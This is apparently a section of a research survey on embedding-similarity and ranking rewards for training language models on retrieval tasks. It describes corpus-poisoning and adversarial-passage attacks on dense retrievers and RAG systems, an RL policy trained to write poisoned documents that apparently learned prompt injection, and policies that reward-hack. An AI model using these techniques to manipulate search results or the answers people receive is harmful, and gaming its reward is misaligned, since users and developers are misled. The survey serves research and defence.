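The explanation of score inflation assumes that the candidates' embeddings share a direction, that a text's embedding can be shifted in that direction while the text stays fluent, and that the reward doesn't take competing candidates into account.

Good evidence supports a shared direction, although its size varies a great deal between encoders. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 text encoders. The average would have a length near 0 if the embeddings pointed in unrelated directions, and 1 if they all pointed the same way. The lengths ranged from 0.19 to 0.86, and 20 of the 38 were above 0.75. Ren and colleagues deliberately added encoders with large means, so the typical encoder probably has a smaller one. For one multilingual encoder, they also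 computed an average over ten languages, which had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the English average.

The length of the mean embedding indicates how much reward generic text could earn. If a text's embedding pointed exactly along the mean, its average similarity to the other texts would equal this length. The average similarity of two random texts is the length squared. The length and its square are 0.85 and 0.72 for multilingual-e5-large-instruct, and 0.19 and 0.04 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. With the first encoder, a policy could therefore earn about 0.85 for text unrelated to the target, if it managed to write text whose embedding points along the mean. In that encoder, the mean direction accounts for most of the similarity between two texts but is of almost no use for telling them apart. When Ren and colleagues removed it from the embeddings and rescaled them to length one, the encoder's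 average benchmark score rose by 0.6 points.

*Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy completely separate regions, though researchers still disagree about why. A text query's embedding can't reach the mean of the image embeddings, and similarities between texts and photographs stay low, often around 0.3. But the photographs' embeddings share a component. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) found that the mean of CLIP's image embeddings was 0.94 times as long as the typical deviation from it, so a little under half of an image embedding's squared length is shared. The share is 90% in the example with the dog and the cat, so that example exaggerates the effect for CLIP.

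Training does not necessarily remove a shared component, because the contrastive loss depends on the differences between similarities, not their overall level. Steck and colleagues found that linear recommendation models, which learn from dot products between users and items, can similarly leave cosine similarities undetermined. For example, two items with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first number of every item's embedding by 3 and dividing the first number of every user's embedding by 3 raises that similarity to 0.8, but leaves all dot products between users and items, and therefore the model's recommendations, unchanged.

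To avoid this, Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine similarity from the start. CLIP's developers did that, and its embeddings still have a large mean. To test whether this mean was just a leftover, Levi and Gilboa shifted the trained image embeddings towards the origin and away from it. The overall loss was lowest near their original position. They suggest that the offset helps with false negatives, which are fitting captions that the loss treats as wrong. A training batch often contains several captions that fit a common scene, but the loss counts only one as correct. An embedding near the mean reduces the loss from the resulting errors.

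### Can fluent text move along it?

If that explanation is right, common content should lie closer to the mean than unusual content. Levi and Gilboa tested this with a measure they call conformity, an item's average cosine similarity to all others in a set. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, conformity had a 0.9998 correlation with similarity to the mean. It was high for ordinary scenes that could be anywhere and low for distinctive people or objects. This suggests that a policy could approach the mean in fluent language by describing common things instead of specific ones. But they compared captions with captions and images with images, so the result does not show that a common caption is closer to all images. GRAPE's rewrites are more direct evidence.

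Research on single words gives mixed evidence on whether common words raise similarity. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that the directions shared by all word embeddings encode a word's frequency more than its meaning. That would fit a policy that gains by using common words. But Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine similarity between BERT embeddings is too low for frequent words compared with human judgements, so common words are not automatically close to everything. Both results are weak evidence about whole texts, for which encoders learn separate embeddings.

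### Does ignoring the competitors always do harm?

A similarity reward ignores competing candidates. This often seems to be a disadvantage, and *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* reports better results with a ranking reward. But a similarity reward doesn't have to lead to score inflation. The query most similar to the dog photograph would have the same embedding as the photograph, and would score 1.00 for the dog and 0.81 for the cat. A policy that got close to this optimum would also rank the dog photograph first.

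*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) took a model trained to imitate human captions and continued training it with CLIP similarity as the only reward. Average cosine similarity between caption and image was 0.34 after this training, compared with 0.30 for the model trained only on human captions. The captions also became better at retrieving their own images, whereas they would have become worse if generic phrases had caused the rise in similarity. They retrieved the right image first 42.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the imitation-trained model and 29.5% for human captions.

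CLIP also did the retrieving, so these numbers can't establish that people would find the captions better. But they do rule out score inflation as the main effect, because inflation would have shown up in CLIP's own rankings. The captions also contained more of the background details that human annotators had listed (20.8% of the words, up from 11.6%). Levi and Gilboa found that captions from this line of work were even less generic than human ones. However, the similarity reward damaged the writing, and one caption ended in "motion position area motionn".

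The outcomes probably differed because the captioner could see the target image, while GRAPE's rewriter usually had only the user's words. Suppose a query mentions only a pet on a lawn, so the dog and the cat are equally likely to be the target. If the policy guesses the dog and matches its embedding exactly, it scores 1.00 when right and 0.81 when wrong, or about 0.90 on average. A text pointing along the mean of the two embeddings scores 0.95 either way. Under a similarity reward, a policy therefore does best by leaving out details it doesn't know. Those omissions alone would not lower recall, but recall would fall if generic phrases also displaced details that the query did contain. Training the same policy with and without access to the target image would be a good test of this explanation.

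*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) offers another explanation for why similarity rewards can work. A CLIP reward improved an image generator, even at drawing the right number of objects, which CLIP is known to judge poorly. The paper attributes this to GRPO, which only needs CLIP to rank the outputs in a group correctly. In a check on ten counting prompts, CLIP gave higher scores when the image and prompt had the same count.

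GRPO's comparison does not remove the shared component, though. It compares several outputs with one target, and for two outputs $q_1$ and $q_2$ the difference in reward is

$$(q_1 - q_2)\cdot z^+ = (q_1 - q_2)\cdot\mu + (q_1 - q_2)\cdot\tilde{z}^+$$

The mean stays in the formula, so the more generic output keeps its advantage. The mean cancels only when we compare several candidates' similarities to the same output, as in a ranking.

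### When the policy writes the document

Even a ranking reward cancels the shared component only when the policy writes queries. A policy that writes documents changes one of the candidates, while the queries stay fixed. Let $\nu$ be the mean of the queries' embeddings, $d$ the embedding of the policy's document and $c$ that of a competing document. Averaged over all queries, the policy's document outscores the competing one by $(d-c)\cdot\nu$, so the shared component doesn't cancel. Suzuki and colleagues used the same formula to explain hubs. A document whose embedding moves towards $\nu$ rises in the results for the average query, whatever the document is about.

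The policy may thus learn to turn its document into a hub, a text that lies close to many queries in the embedding space. If the reward covers only queries that the document really answers, this can look like an improvement, because the reward doesn't measure the other searches in which the document now ranks too high. An attacker can also create a hub deliberately, by optimising a text to lie close to as many queries as possible.

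## Adversarial passages and the poisoning of retrieval corpora

Security researchers build hubs on purpose to test how easily someone could manipulate a search engine. An adversarial passage is a text optimised so that an encoder places it near queries it doesn't answer. Corpus poisoning means inserting such passages, or other misleading texts, into a searchable collection so that they reach the people or models who search it. The attackers in these experiments can usually read the encoder's weights, which gives them an advantage over a policy in training.

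### Collisions

An adversarial example is usually an input that someone has changed slightly, without changing its meaning, so that a model misjudges it. Song, Rush and Shmatikov's *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) studies the reverse case, in which a model judges unrelated texts to be similar in meaning. For an encoder, a collision is a pair of unrelated texts with nearly the same embedding. Song and colleagues define collisions more broadly because some of the models they attacked read both texts together and output a score without comparing embeddings.

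One target was an encoder that picks the best reply to a dialogue from 20 candidates. For each of 1,000 dialogues, a search with access to the encoder's weights built a false reply. The search could not use words from the dialogue or the words most similar to it, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the results. The false replies were nonsense, but they ranked first 99.8% of the time. Their similarity scores averaged 23.8, compared with 17.1 for the correct replies, so a reward based on similarity would have been higher on average for the false replies. When the search also had to keep the text fluent, the false replies still ranked first 86.0% of the time, with an average score of 22.2.

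Whole documents were harder to promote. Song and colleagues inserted collisions into irrelevant newspaper articles that a reranker had placed between ranks 900 and 1,000. Unconstrained collisions moved 49.9% of the articles into the top ten, and fluent ones moved 12.3%.

Whether a collision worked also depended on the model. Of the unconstrained collisions built against a BERT paraphrase detector, 64.5% also worked on a copy trained with a different random seed, but none worked on RoBERTa, a similar network with different pretraining.

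### One passage for many queries

A collision matches a single target. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for a passage that would rank high for many queries, including ones the attacker had never seen. Given a set $Q$ of sample queries, they searched for the passage $a$ with the highest average similarity to them:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E(q)\cdot E(a)$$

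Here $E$ is the embedding of a query or passage. The average similarity between $a$ and the queries is $\nu \cdot E(a)$, where $\nu$ is again the mean query embedding. The attack therefore deliberately maximises the same quantity that a document-writing policy can raise by becoming more generic.

The search starts from an ordinary passage of 50 tokens and replaces one token at a time. Testing the whole vocabulary at every step would take too long, so the search first estimates the effect of each replacement. If $g$ is the gradient of the average similarity with respect to a token's vector $e$, a replacement with vector $e'$ changes the similarity by roughly $(e'-e)\cdot g$. The search computes the exact similarity only for the replacements with the highest estimates, keeps the best one and moves on to another token. To make several passages, Zhong and colleagues grouped queries with similar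 embeddings and built one passage for each group.

They counted an attack as successful for a test query if at least one adversarial passage reached the top 20 results. Against Contriever, an encoder trained without labelled question–passage pairs, a single adversarial passage in a corpus of 2.7 million succeeded for 84.2% of unseen queries from Natural Questions. Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever was much harder to attack. One passage had no effect, and 50 passages succeeded for 18.8% of queries. With 500 passages, attacks succeeded for at least 50% of queries on every single-vector retriever they tested.

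The passages also worked on other topics. With 50 passages built from Natural Questions, the attack on Contriever succeeded for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection and 69.6% in a collection of arguments. The passages hardly worked on other encoders, with success rates below 0.5% even when the two encoders were closely related.

Zhong and colleagues' attack failed against BM25, even when they optimised passages against it directly. The search produced texts such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, and none reached the top 20 for any query. Such texts would be expected to fail because BM25 limits how much repeating a word can raise a passage's score.

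### What the reproduction changed

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the published code and confirmed the main results. One passage against Contriever succeeded for 80.1% of queries, close to the original 84.2%, and the success rate for transfer between encoders was again almost always zero.

Li and colleagues' results differed from the original paper's for two encoders. For a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, the original paper reported a success rate of 0.5% with one passage, while Li and colleagues measured 48.4%. They suspect a typing error in the original paper but had received no reply from its authors. For Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, they found that 50 passages succeeded for 7.0% of queries, compared with 18.8% in the original paper. Fine-tuning on labelled pairs therefore seems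 to protect an encoder less reliably than the original paper suggested.

Li and colleagues also cut the attack's time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes by computing the queries' mean embedding once, instead of comparing the passage with every query. They then replaced the queries with documents from the collection, so the attacker didn't need to know any queries. Against both versions of Contriever, adversarial passages amounting to 0.01% of a small collection (one to six passages) succeeded for more than 80% of queries. The same attack barely affected Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever or Dragon+, a stronger and more recent one.

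Contriever is so vulnerable partly because it ranks by the raw dot product, which grows with the length of a passage's embedding. In one of Li and colleagues' attacks, the adversarial passages' embeddings had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. A passage whose embedding is five times as long needs only a fifth of the cosine similarity to get the same score, so an adversarial passage with a cosine just above 0.12 can outrank a relevant passage with a cosine of 0.6.

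Limiting the length of embeddings removes this advantage. When Zhong and colleagues capped it at 1.75, the success rate of 50 passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, and the share of queries with a correct passage in the top 20 fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Ranking by cosine similarity, which ignores length, lowered the success rate to zero and the retrieval accuracy to 49.8%. Most similarity rewards already use cosine similarity, so a policy can exploit the direction of its embedding but not the length.

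### A stronger search on more encoders

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) tested whether a better search would succeed against encoders that had seemed robust. They attacked nine of them, five of which use cosine similarity. Each passage began with a fixed harmful statement, followed by up to 100 tokens that the search could change.

When the attacker knew the exact query, the adversarial passage ranked first among 8.8 million passages every time, for all nine encoders. With the small encoder MiniLM, the harmful statement alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.016 to the query. Adding copies of the query raised this to 0.618, and the optimised tokens raised it to 0.974. With E5, another small encoder, the three averages were 0.685, 0.881 and 0.971. This setting is closest to a reward that compares an output with one fixed reference, so such a reward could give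 an almost perfect score to a hostile, off-topic text.

The attack was harder when the attacker didn't know the queries. The table shows the share of unseen queries for which an adversarial passage reached the top ten. The third column shows results for queries about a single concept, such as Harry Potter, averaged over eight concepts.

| Encoder | Similarity | One concept, 10 passages | Any topic, 100 passages |
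|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | Dot product | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 26.5% | 0.5% |

The embeddings of queries on many topics point in different directions, so no single text can lie close to all of them. To check how much of the remaining difficulty came from the search, Ben-Tov and Sharif placed hypothetical documents exactly at the centre of each group of queries, without finding any text that had those embeddings. For queries on one concept, the real passages achieved most of the success of these ideal ones, so a better search would gain fairly little from the same number of passages.

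Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that encoders using the dot product are more vulnerable. In the table, this difference is mostly due to the two versions of Contriever, and the other two dot-product encoders fall in the middle. Their other explanation seems stronger. Among the cosine encoders, those that give high scores to unrelated texts were easier to attack. E5 does this and MiniLM mostly does not, which fits the short mean embedding that Ren and colleagues measured for MiniLM. If all embeddings share a large component, the queries lie closer together, so one passage can be near more of them. However, the link between high scores for unrelated texts and vulnerability is a correlation across a handful of encoders that also differ in other ways.

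Newer encoders built on language models were not much safer. A passage optimised for one known query reached the top ten every time with both Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion parameters) and Stella (1.5 billion). For queries on one concept, Qwen3-Embedding was about as vulnerable as the average of the nine older encoders, and Stella was slightly more robust.

### Readable text from scores alone

Most of the passages described so far are gibberish, which makes them easy to filter out. The standard filter removes any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this method separated Zhong and colleagues' passages from normal ones almost perfectly.

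The filter works less well when the attacker expects it. Song and colleagues found that a threshold that caught 90% of their unconstrained collisions would also have removed at most 5.2% of the genuine text in any of five datasets. Catching 90% of their fluent collisions would have removed between 13.7% and 94.9%. Ben-Tov and Sharif penalized high perplexity in their search, and the new passages kept most of their success against E5 after filtering.

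*Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) presents the closest of these methods to reinforcement learning, since it needs only similarity scores from the encoder. A language model writes a passage token by token, proposing several continuations at each step. The program scores every continuation for readability and for similarity to a group of target queries, then extends the best 30. To score readability, it asks a language model whether the text is readable and compares the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no".

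Zhang and colleagues used the method to promote documents with a biased opinion about a subject. These documents reached the top ten for 60.8% of queries mentioning the subject with Contriever, 36.0% with the encoder GTE, and 41.0% with GTE-Qwen2, an encoder built on a language model. Making the documents readable reduced their success relatively little. Documents from BEAST, an earlier search of the same type that does not account for readability, ranked first for 24.0% of queries with Contriever, compared with 18.4% for the readable documents.

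A second kind of filter uses GPT-4o's rating of how readable a text is. At a threshold that caught 80% of BEAST's documents, it removed no legitimate ones. To catch 80% of Zhang and colleagues' documents, it had to remove 63.3% of the legitimate ones, whereas the perplexity filter would have removed 16.7%. A filter that works on one kind of attack can fail once the attacker optimises for a similar score. A separate check used texts that were roughly as readable as the search aimed to make them. Three people found these texts fairly readable, rating them 3.9 out of 5 on average, while GPT-4o rated them 2.1.

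The readable documents also transferred poorly between encoders. Making a text fluent therefore doesn't make it work against other encoders if a search has tuned it to one.

### Being retrieved and changing the answer

A poisoned document does more damage when a language model reads the search results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which answers the question. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, to succeed, a poisoned document must rank high enough for the model to receive it, and its content must then lead the model to the false answer.

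PoisonedRAG, the usual baseline in this research, starts each document with the target question, which helps retrieval, and follows it with a text that supports the false answer. A second version replaces the question with a string optimised on the encoder's gradients. Yang and colleagues inserted five such documents per question into a system that reads five documents. The system retrieved 96% of the documents with the optimised string and 91% of those with the plain question. But Llama3-8B gave the false answer to 72.6% of questions with the plain-question version and only 44.2% with the optimised one. Optimising the string for the encoder can apparently make the document less convincing. With two other language models, the difference between the versions was small.

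Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages were retrieved more often than they changed the answer. The researchers hid ten passages attacking Harry Potter in the first book of the series, then loaded the series into OpenWebUI, a widely used chat application. The search found at least one of the passages for 65% of questions about Potter, and 35% of the answers turned negative. For Zhang and colleagues' documents, retrieval was the harder step. With Contriever as the retriever, the documents reached the top five results for 46% of queries. When they did, Llama repeated the intended negative opinion 76% of the time, so the attack worked for about 35% of all queries.

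### A policy trained to poison

In *RIPRAG*, Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning to write poisoned documents. The policy receives a question and a false answer, and a program adds the policy's document to the collection of a RAG system. The program sees only whether the system then gives the false answer. The reward is

$$R = \lambda\, r_{\text{success}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{similarity}}$$

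where $r_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the system outputs the false answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. The similarity reward depends on the BM25 score between the question and the document, and on whether the document contains the false answer. The paper's text describes it as a weighted sum, while its formula takes the smallest of the BM25 score, a fixed cap and the 0-or-1 check for the answer. The cap is there "to avoid reward hacking". Without it, the policy could presumably keep gaining reward by adding more of the question's words.

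Lv and colleagues compared the policy with PoisonedRAG on a fairly realistic system that combines two encoders and a reranker. With one inserted document per question from Natural Questions, the policy's success rate was 94%, compared with 29% for PoisonedRAG, when GLM4-9B wrote the answers. The rates were 76% and 32% with Qwen3-8B, and 52% and 23% with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time in a simpler system with Qwen3-8B and three documents per question. The table gives the share of questions for which the attack succeeded.

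| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52% | 75% | 48% |
| Trained policy | 72% | 82% | 78% |
| Without the success reward | 48% | 76% | 20% |
| Without the similarity reward | 9% | 24% | 6% |
| With GRPO's usual comparison | 17% | 61% | 14% |
| With a penalty for leaving the reference model | 50% | 66% | 55% |

Without the similarity reward, the policy learned very little, probably because early documents almost never succeeded, so almost all received a reward of 0. With only the similarity reward, it did about as well as PoisonedRAG on two of the three datasets. BM25 is a good guide to whether a document will be retrieved, but apart from the check for the false answer, it doesn't measure whether the document will make the model give that answer. On MS MARCO, removing the success reward lowered the success rate by 58 percentage points.

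GRPO did badly here because all the documents written for one question share the same success reward. If GRPO compares only those documents with one another, that reward is constant and cancels out of every advantage. Lv and colleagues instead compared each reward with the average over the whole batch of questions, so a successful attack on one question was compared with failures on others.

The paper prints one of the policy's documents in full. The document repeats the question, explains what a text would have to state to produce the false answer, and then concludes that a writer born in 1933 was born before Arthur Conan Doyle, who was born in 1859. Lv and colleagues interpret the explanation as prompt injection (text that a language model treats as an instruction) that the policy learned during training. The explanation also reads like a model restating its own task, so it may have started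 as an accident that earned reward. In either case, a policy rewarded with BM25 would be expected to restate the question.

The policy's success shows that reinforcement learning, using only scores, can find documents that get past several retrieval components at once. This is not exploitation of the reward, because the policy was doing what its developers wanted.

### Defences and what they cost

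The defence that needs the least computation removes any retrieved document that contains nearly the whole query. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that this filter kept the success rates of PoisonedRAG and two other kinds of attack below 12% on every dataset and model they tested. Without an attack, the filter had little effect on accuracy because normal documents rarely repeat a full query. It would probably reduce accuracy more in a collection with many FAQ pages, or one that Doc2Query has expanded with likely questions.

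Studies disagree about how well rerankers defend against poisoned documents. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one on 1,000 ordinary examples from the same dataset, with no attacks among them. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and accuracy without an attack rose from 33.4% to 37.4%. Jung and colleagues found that reranking did little against documents that contain the query. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues appended the question to every candidate before reranking, so a poisoned document no longer stood out by containing it. Tamber and Lin's results for query stuffing also suggest that a reranker alone isn't enough.

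Yang and colleagues then built a stronger attack by prompting a language model to write focused, confident passages in a style that rerankers score highly. In a second version, they changed about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score further. The passages had a higher average perplexity than normal documents (55 compared with 32 on Natural Questions), but the two ranges overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them.

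They tested two more elaborate defences on top of the reranker. TrustRAG removes retrieved documents whose embeddings form an unusually tight cluster, as well as documents that contradict the language model's internal knowledge. RobustRAG, a form of certified aggregation, draws on each document separately and combines the results so that a minority of poisoned documents provably can't determine the answer. The table gives the success rates for Llama3-8B with five poisoned documents per question.

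| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Prompted passages | With changed characters | Minutes per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker only | 34.8% | 63.0% | 72.2% | 3.4 |
| Reranker and RobustRAG | 28.8% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 25.3 |
| Reranker and TrustRAG | 21.8% | 36.0% | 48.0% | 16.8 |

RobustRAG made the system more than seven times slower and hardly reduced the success of the stronger attacks. Its guarantee holds only while poisoned documents are a minority of those retrieved, and here they could fill all five places. It works better against an attacker with few documents. Lv and colleagues note that an attack with fewer documents than the defence's threshold can never succeed. With three documents, which matched the threshold, their attack policy succeeded on 24% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 94% using only one document and no defence.

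TrustRAG reduced the attacks more, but besides adding running time, it can greatly lower accuracy when there is no attack. Jung and colleagues tested it on NeoQA, a dataset about invented events, whose answers a language model can't have learned in training. TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy without any attack fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. On older datasets, a model can often answer from memory, which hides the loss of good documents.

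Jung and colleagues' own attack avoids the signs that these defences look for. Its documents mix false statements with relevant and harmless text, don't repeat the query, and have embeddings that are spread out instead of clustered. Averaged over seven defences on HotpotQA, the attack produced the false answer for 61.80% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.09% with Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the smaller commercial models. The attacker inserted ten documents per question, which together made up 0.019% of the collection.

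### From deliberate search to training

A policy starts from fluent text, so it is unlikely to produce the gibberish passages at first. If the policy gives each token in a 30-token passage a 5% probability, it would write that exact passage about once in $10^{39}$ attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce it in practice. But training can build up such a passage gradually. If a single odd word raises the score, that word becomes more likely, and later outputs can add another. The CLIP-trained captioner whose sentences broke down into repeated fragments is an example of a model moving away from fluent text in such steps under a similarity reward.

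Adversarial Decoding is the better comparison, because it needs only scores and starts from a language model's suggestions. It still gets more detailed feedback than a policy does. With 30 texts in progress, ten continuations each and 30 steps, it scores about 9,000 unfinished passages to produce one document, measuring after each token whether the similarity rose. In ordinary GRPO training, the policy gets one score for a finished text. But the search starts again for every new target, while a policy keeps what it has learned.

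A more important difference is how much information each has about the target. Ben-Tov and Sharif's search reached a similarity of 0.97 because it could compare every draft with the query's embedding. A policy that writes an answer usually has no access to the reference text, so it can't tune the answer to that text's embedding. It can only learn features that raise the score for many prompts, such as generic phrases whose embeddings lie near the mean of the references. Lv and colleagues' policy had much more information about its target, because its prompt contained the question that its document had to match.

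For this reason, the single-query results probably overstate what a policy would achieve when its target is hidden. Zhong and colleagues' passages for unseen queries are a fairer guide. Those passages worked extremely well against Contriever but much less well against most other encoders, at least when the queries could be on any topic. A developer whose cosine reward uses an encoder with a short mean embedding would then face less risk from text that scores well across many queries, though the evidence comes from search, not training runs.

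The poor transfer between encoders helps detect exploitation. If a policy's text exploits a peculiarity of one encoder to gain similarity, a second encoder with different pretraining will probably give it a low score. This check would miss a policy that restates the question, because restating it raises the score under almost every retriever that Tamber and Lin or Ben-Tov and Sharif tested.

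## Models trained to write search queries

A model trained to write search queries rewrites a user's question, a fixed search engine runs the result, and a retrieval score such as nDCG@10 is the reward. Such a model can do less damage than one that writes documents, because it can't change the collection and nobody has to read its queries. This set-up has produced some of the largest real gains from ranking rewards. Researchers have also found models copying the user's question, writing the likely answer into the query, and hedging by naming several things the user might have meant. It is not obvious whether these habits count as exploitation.

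### Strange queries that work

In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with PPO, which preceded GRPO and compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. In one task, the policy wrote queries to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the studies that a systematic review had cited. The reward was 5.0 if at least 70% of them appeared in the first 3,000 results, and it fell in steps to −3.5 if fewer than 5% did. On new questions, the trained policy found 65.1% of the studies. Searching with the original questions found 10.4%, the same model before training found 6.6%, and a larger model trained to imitate reference queries found 24.7%.

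Some of this gain may come from how the labels were created. For a question about the drug desmopressin, the policy's query ended in "AND (Randomized Controlled Trial)", although the question didn't mention trials. Medical reviews often cite mainly trials, so the addition fits the labels. It helps someone writing such a review, but not someone looking for case reports.

When Jiang and colleagues trained the policy to write queries without reasoning first, it found only 51.9% of the studies. By training step 600, its queries repeated phrases such as "ovarian atrophy" many times. Jiang and colleagues think the policy earned rewards for long queries early on and then kept making them longer.

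Repeating a word in a query can improve retrieval, because BM25 then gives that word more weight. In another task, the policy had to find evidence about the false claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed". Used as the query, the claim retrieved pages about unemployment. The policy instead wrote a clumsy logical formula that contained the name four times and "unemployed" once, and the article about Dennis, a motor-racing executive, ranked first.

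### Copying the question

*SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that query rewriters often learned to return the user's question unchanged. The paper reproduced earlier methods on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two documents, using the dense retriever BGE-base. Its reproduction of DeepRetrieval, based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, reached an nDCG@10 of 0.668, compared with 0.663 for the original questions.

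Copying the question works because the retriever, BGE, is already good at these questions. Its developers trained it on HotpotQA's training questions, and even sensible rewording can lower its scores. For "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?", GPT-4o wrote a query asking for both birth dates, and neither of the two correct documents appeared in the top ten results. Jiang and colleagues' policy repeated the question word for word and scored 0.88. They had also instructed it in the prompt to keep the original query if no expansion would help.

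GRPO makes the habit hard to break. Once every output in a group is a copy, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty $p$ from the reward $r$ whenever the rewrite $q'$ was identical to the question $q$:

$$r_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} r - p & \text{if } q' = q \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They also changed the prompt to encourage rewriting. The table shows the effect of each change on HotpotQA. (The penalty was 0.02 in this comparison, while the paper's main text gives 0.05.)

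| Training condition | nDCG@10 | Share of questions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows keeping the question | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Prompt encourages rewriting, with penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt produced the whole improvement in retrieval. The penalty nearly eliminated copying but did not improve retrieval. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty forced changes to questions that were already optimal. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.002 is too small to confirm it. In a separate comparison, they subtracted a baseline, such as the median reward of the batch, from every reward. If the baseline is the same for all rewrites of a question, subtracting it should have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the baseline. The score on HotpotQA still differed by 0.002 from the run with the plain reward.

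The penalty also applies only to exact copies of the question. Suppose a group has 15 copies and one rewrite that adds a meaningless word, and all 16 have the same nDCG@10. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rewrite gets an advantage of +3.87 and each copy gets −0.26, however small the penalty is. A policy could therefore learn to make pointless edits, which would raise the share of questions changed without improving retrieval.

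Copying the user's question doesn't fit this report's definition of exploitation, although Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking. The copy retrieves the same results as the original. Before training, Qwen3-4B's rewrites scored 0.637, worse than the original questions, so a model that learns to copy no longer lowers the score. The drawback is that it misses the improvement possible with better rewrites, such as GPT-4.1's, which scored 0.712 without training on this task.

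Copying the original query is also sometimes the best choice. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) reports that a language model's rewrites lowered nDCG@10 for 35.3% of queries in FiQA, a collection of financial questions. A simple classifier was only slightly better than chance at predicting which queries would score lower.

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses scores to decide when a rewriter should leave a query unchanged. The rewriter, which runs in TikTok's video search, produces 30 rewrites of each training query. If the original query outscores all 30 by a set margin, it becomes the preferred output in training. This seems better than a fixed penalty, because it rewards copying only when the rewrites are worse.

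### Writing the answer into the query

Most rewriters have to add something that the user didn't write. In an example from Wang and colleagues' prompt, "Where was the CEO of SpaceX born?" becomes "Where was Elon Musk, the CEO of SpaceX, born?" The prompt also forbids "hallucinated or assumed answers", so the rewriter may add Musk's name but not his birthplace, Pretoria.

Jiang and colleagues' policy had no such rule and often wrote answers into its queries. They call this knowledge injection. To measure it, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find text in each query that matched an accepted answer and that nobody could have derived from the question alone. They then removed that text and ran the search again.

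The paper gives two sets of injection rates and doesn't explain the difference. The table shows both, along with the share of questions for which BM25's first result contained an accepted answer.

| Dataset | Original question | Trained policy | Injection rate, main text | Injection rate, appendix | Performance without the injected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.9% | 35.5% | 22.1% | 33.4% | Still strong |
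| TriviaQA | 48.2% | 58.4% | 41.5% | 56.9% | Much lower |
| SQuAD | 36.5% | 38.5% | 4.6% | 10.5% | Almost unchanged |

The last column paraphrases the paper, which plots these results without giving the numbers in its text. Both sets of rates put the datasets in the same order, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Most of the gain on TriviaQA came from answers the model had already learned, while better wording also helped on Natural Questions.

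Jiang and colleagues see this as adaptive, and there is a good case for that view. A wrong name in the query tends to retrieve the wrong passages and lower the reward, so training should favour guesses only where they are usually right. The policy seldom injected answers on SQuAD, where questions often concern details of a particular passage that a small model will rarely know, such as which player led the Broncos with 105 receptions. Even when the model already knows the answer, the search can find a supporting document for readers who want to check it.

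Both the reward and the evaluation count a passage as correct if it contains an accepted answer, even if it doesn't answer the question. For "What is another term for the pivot mounting?", a passage on hydraulic cylinders counts because it lists "trunnion mounts" among several types. For a question about the number of a Star Trek film, the accepted answers are "II", "2" and "two", so a passage containing any of these counts. If the query contains the answer, BM25 favors passages with the same string that the score requires. Part of the gain may therefore come from passages that mention the answer but don't help anyone establish it. Testing whether a reader or a language model answers better with the retrieved passages would separate this part of the gain from better retrieval of useful passages.

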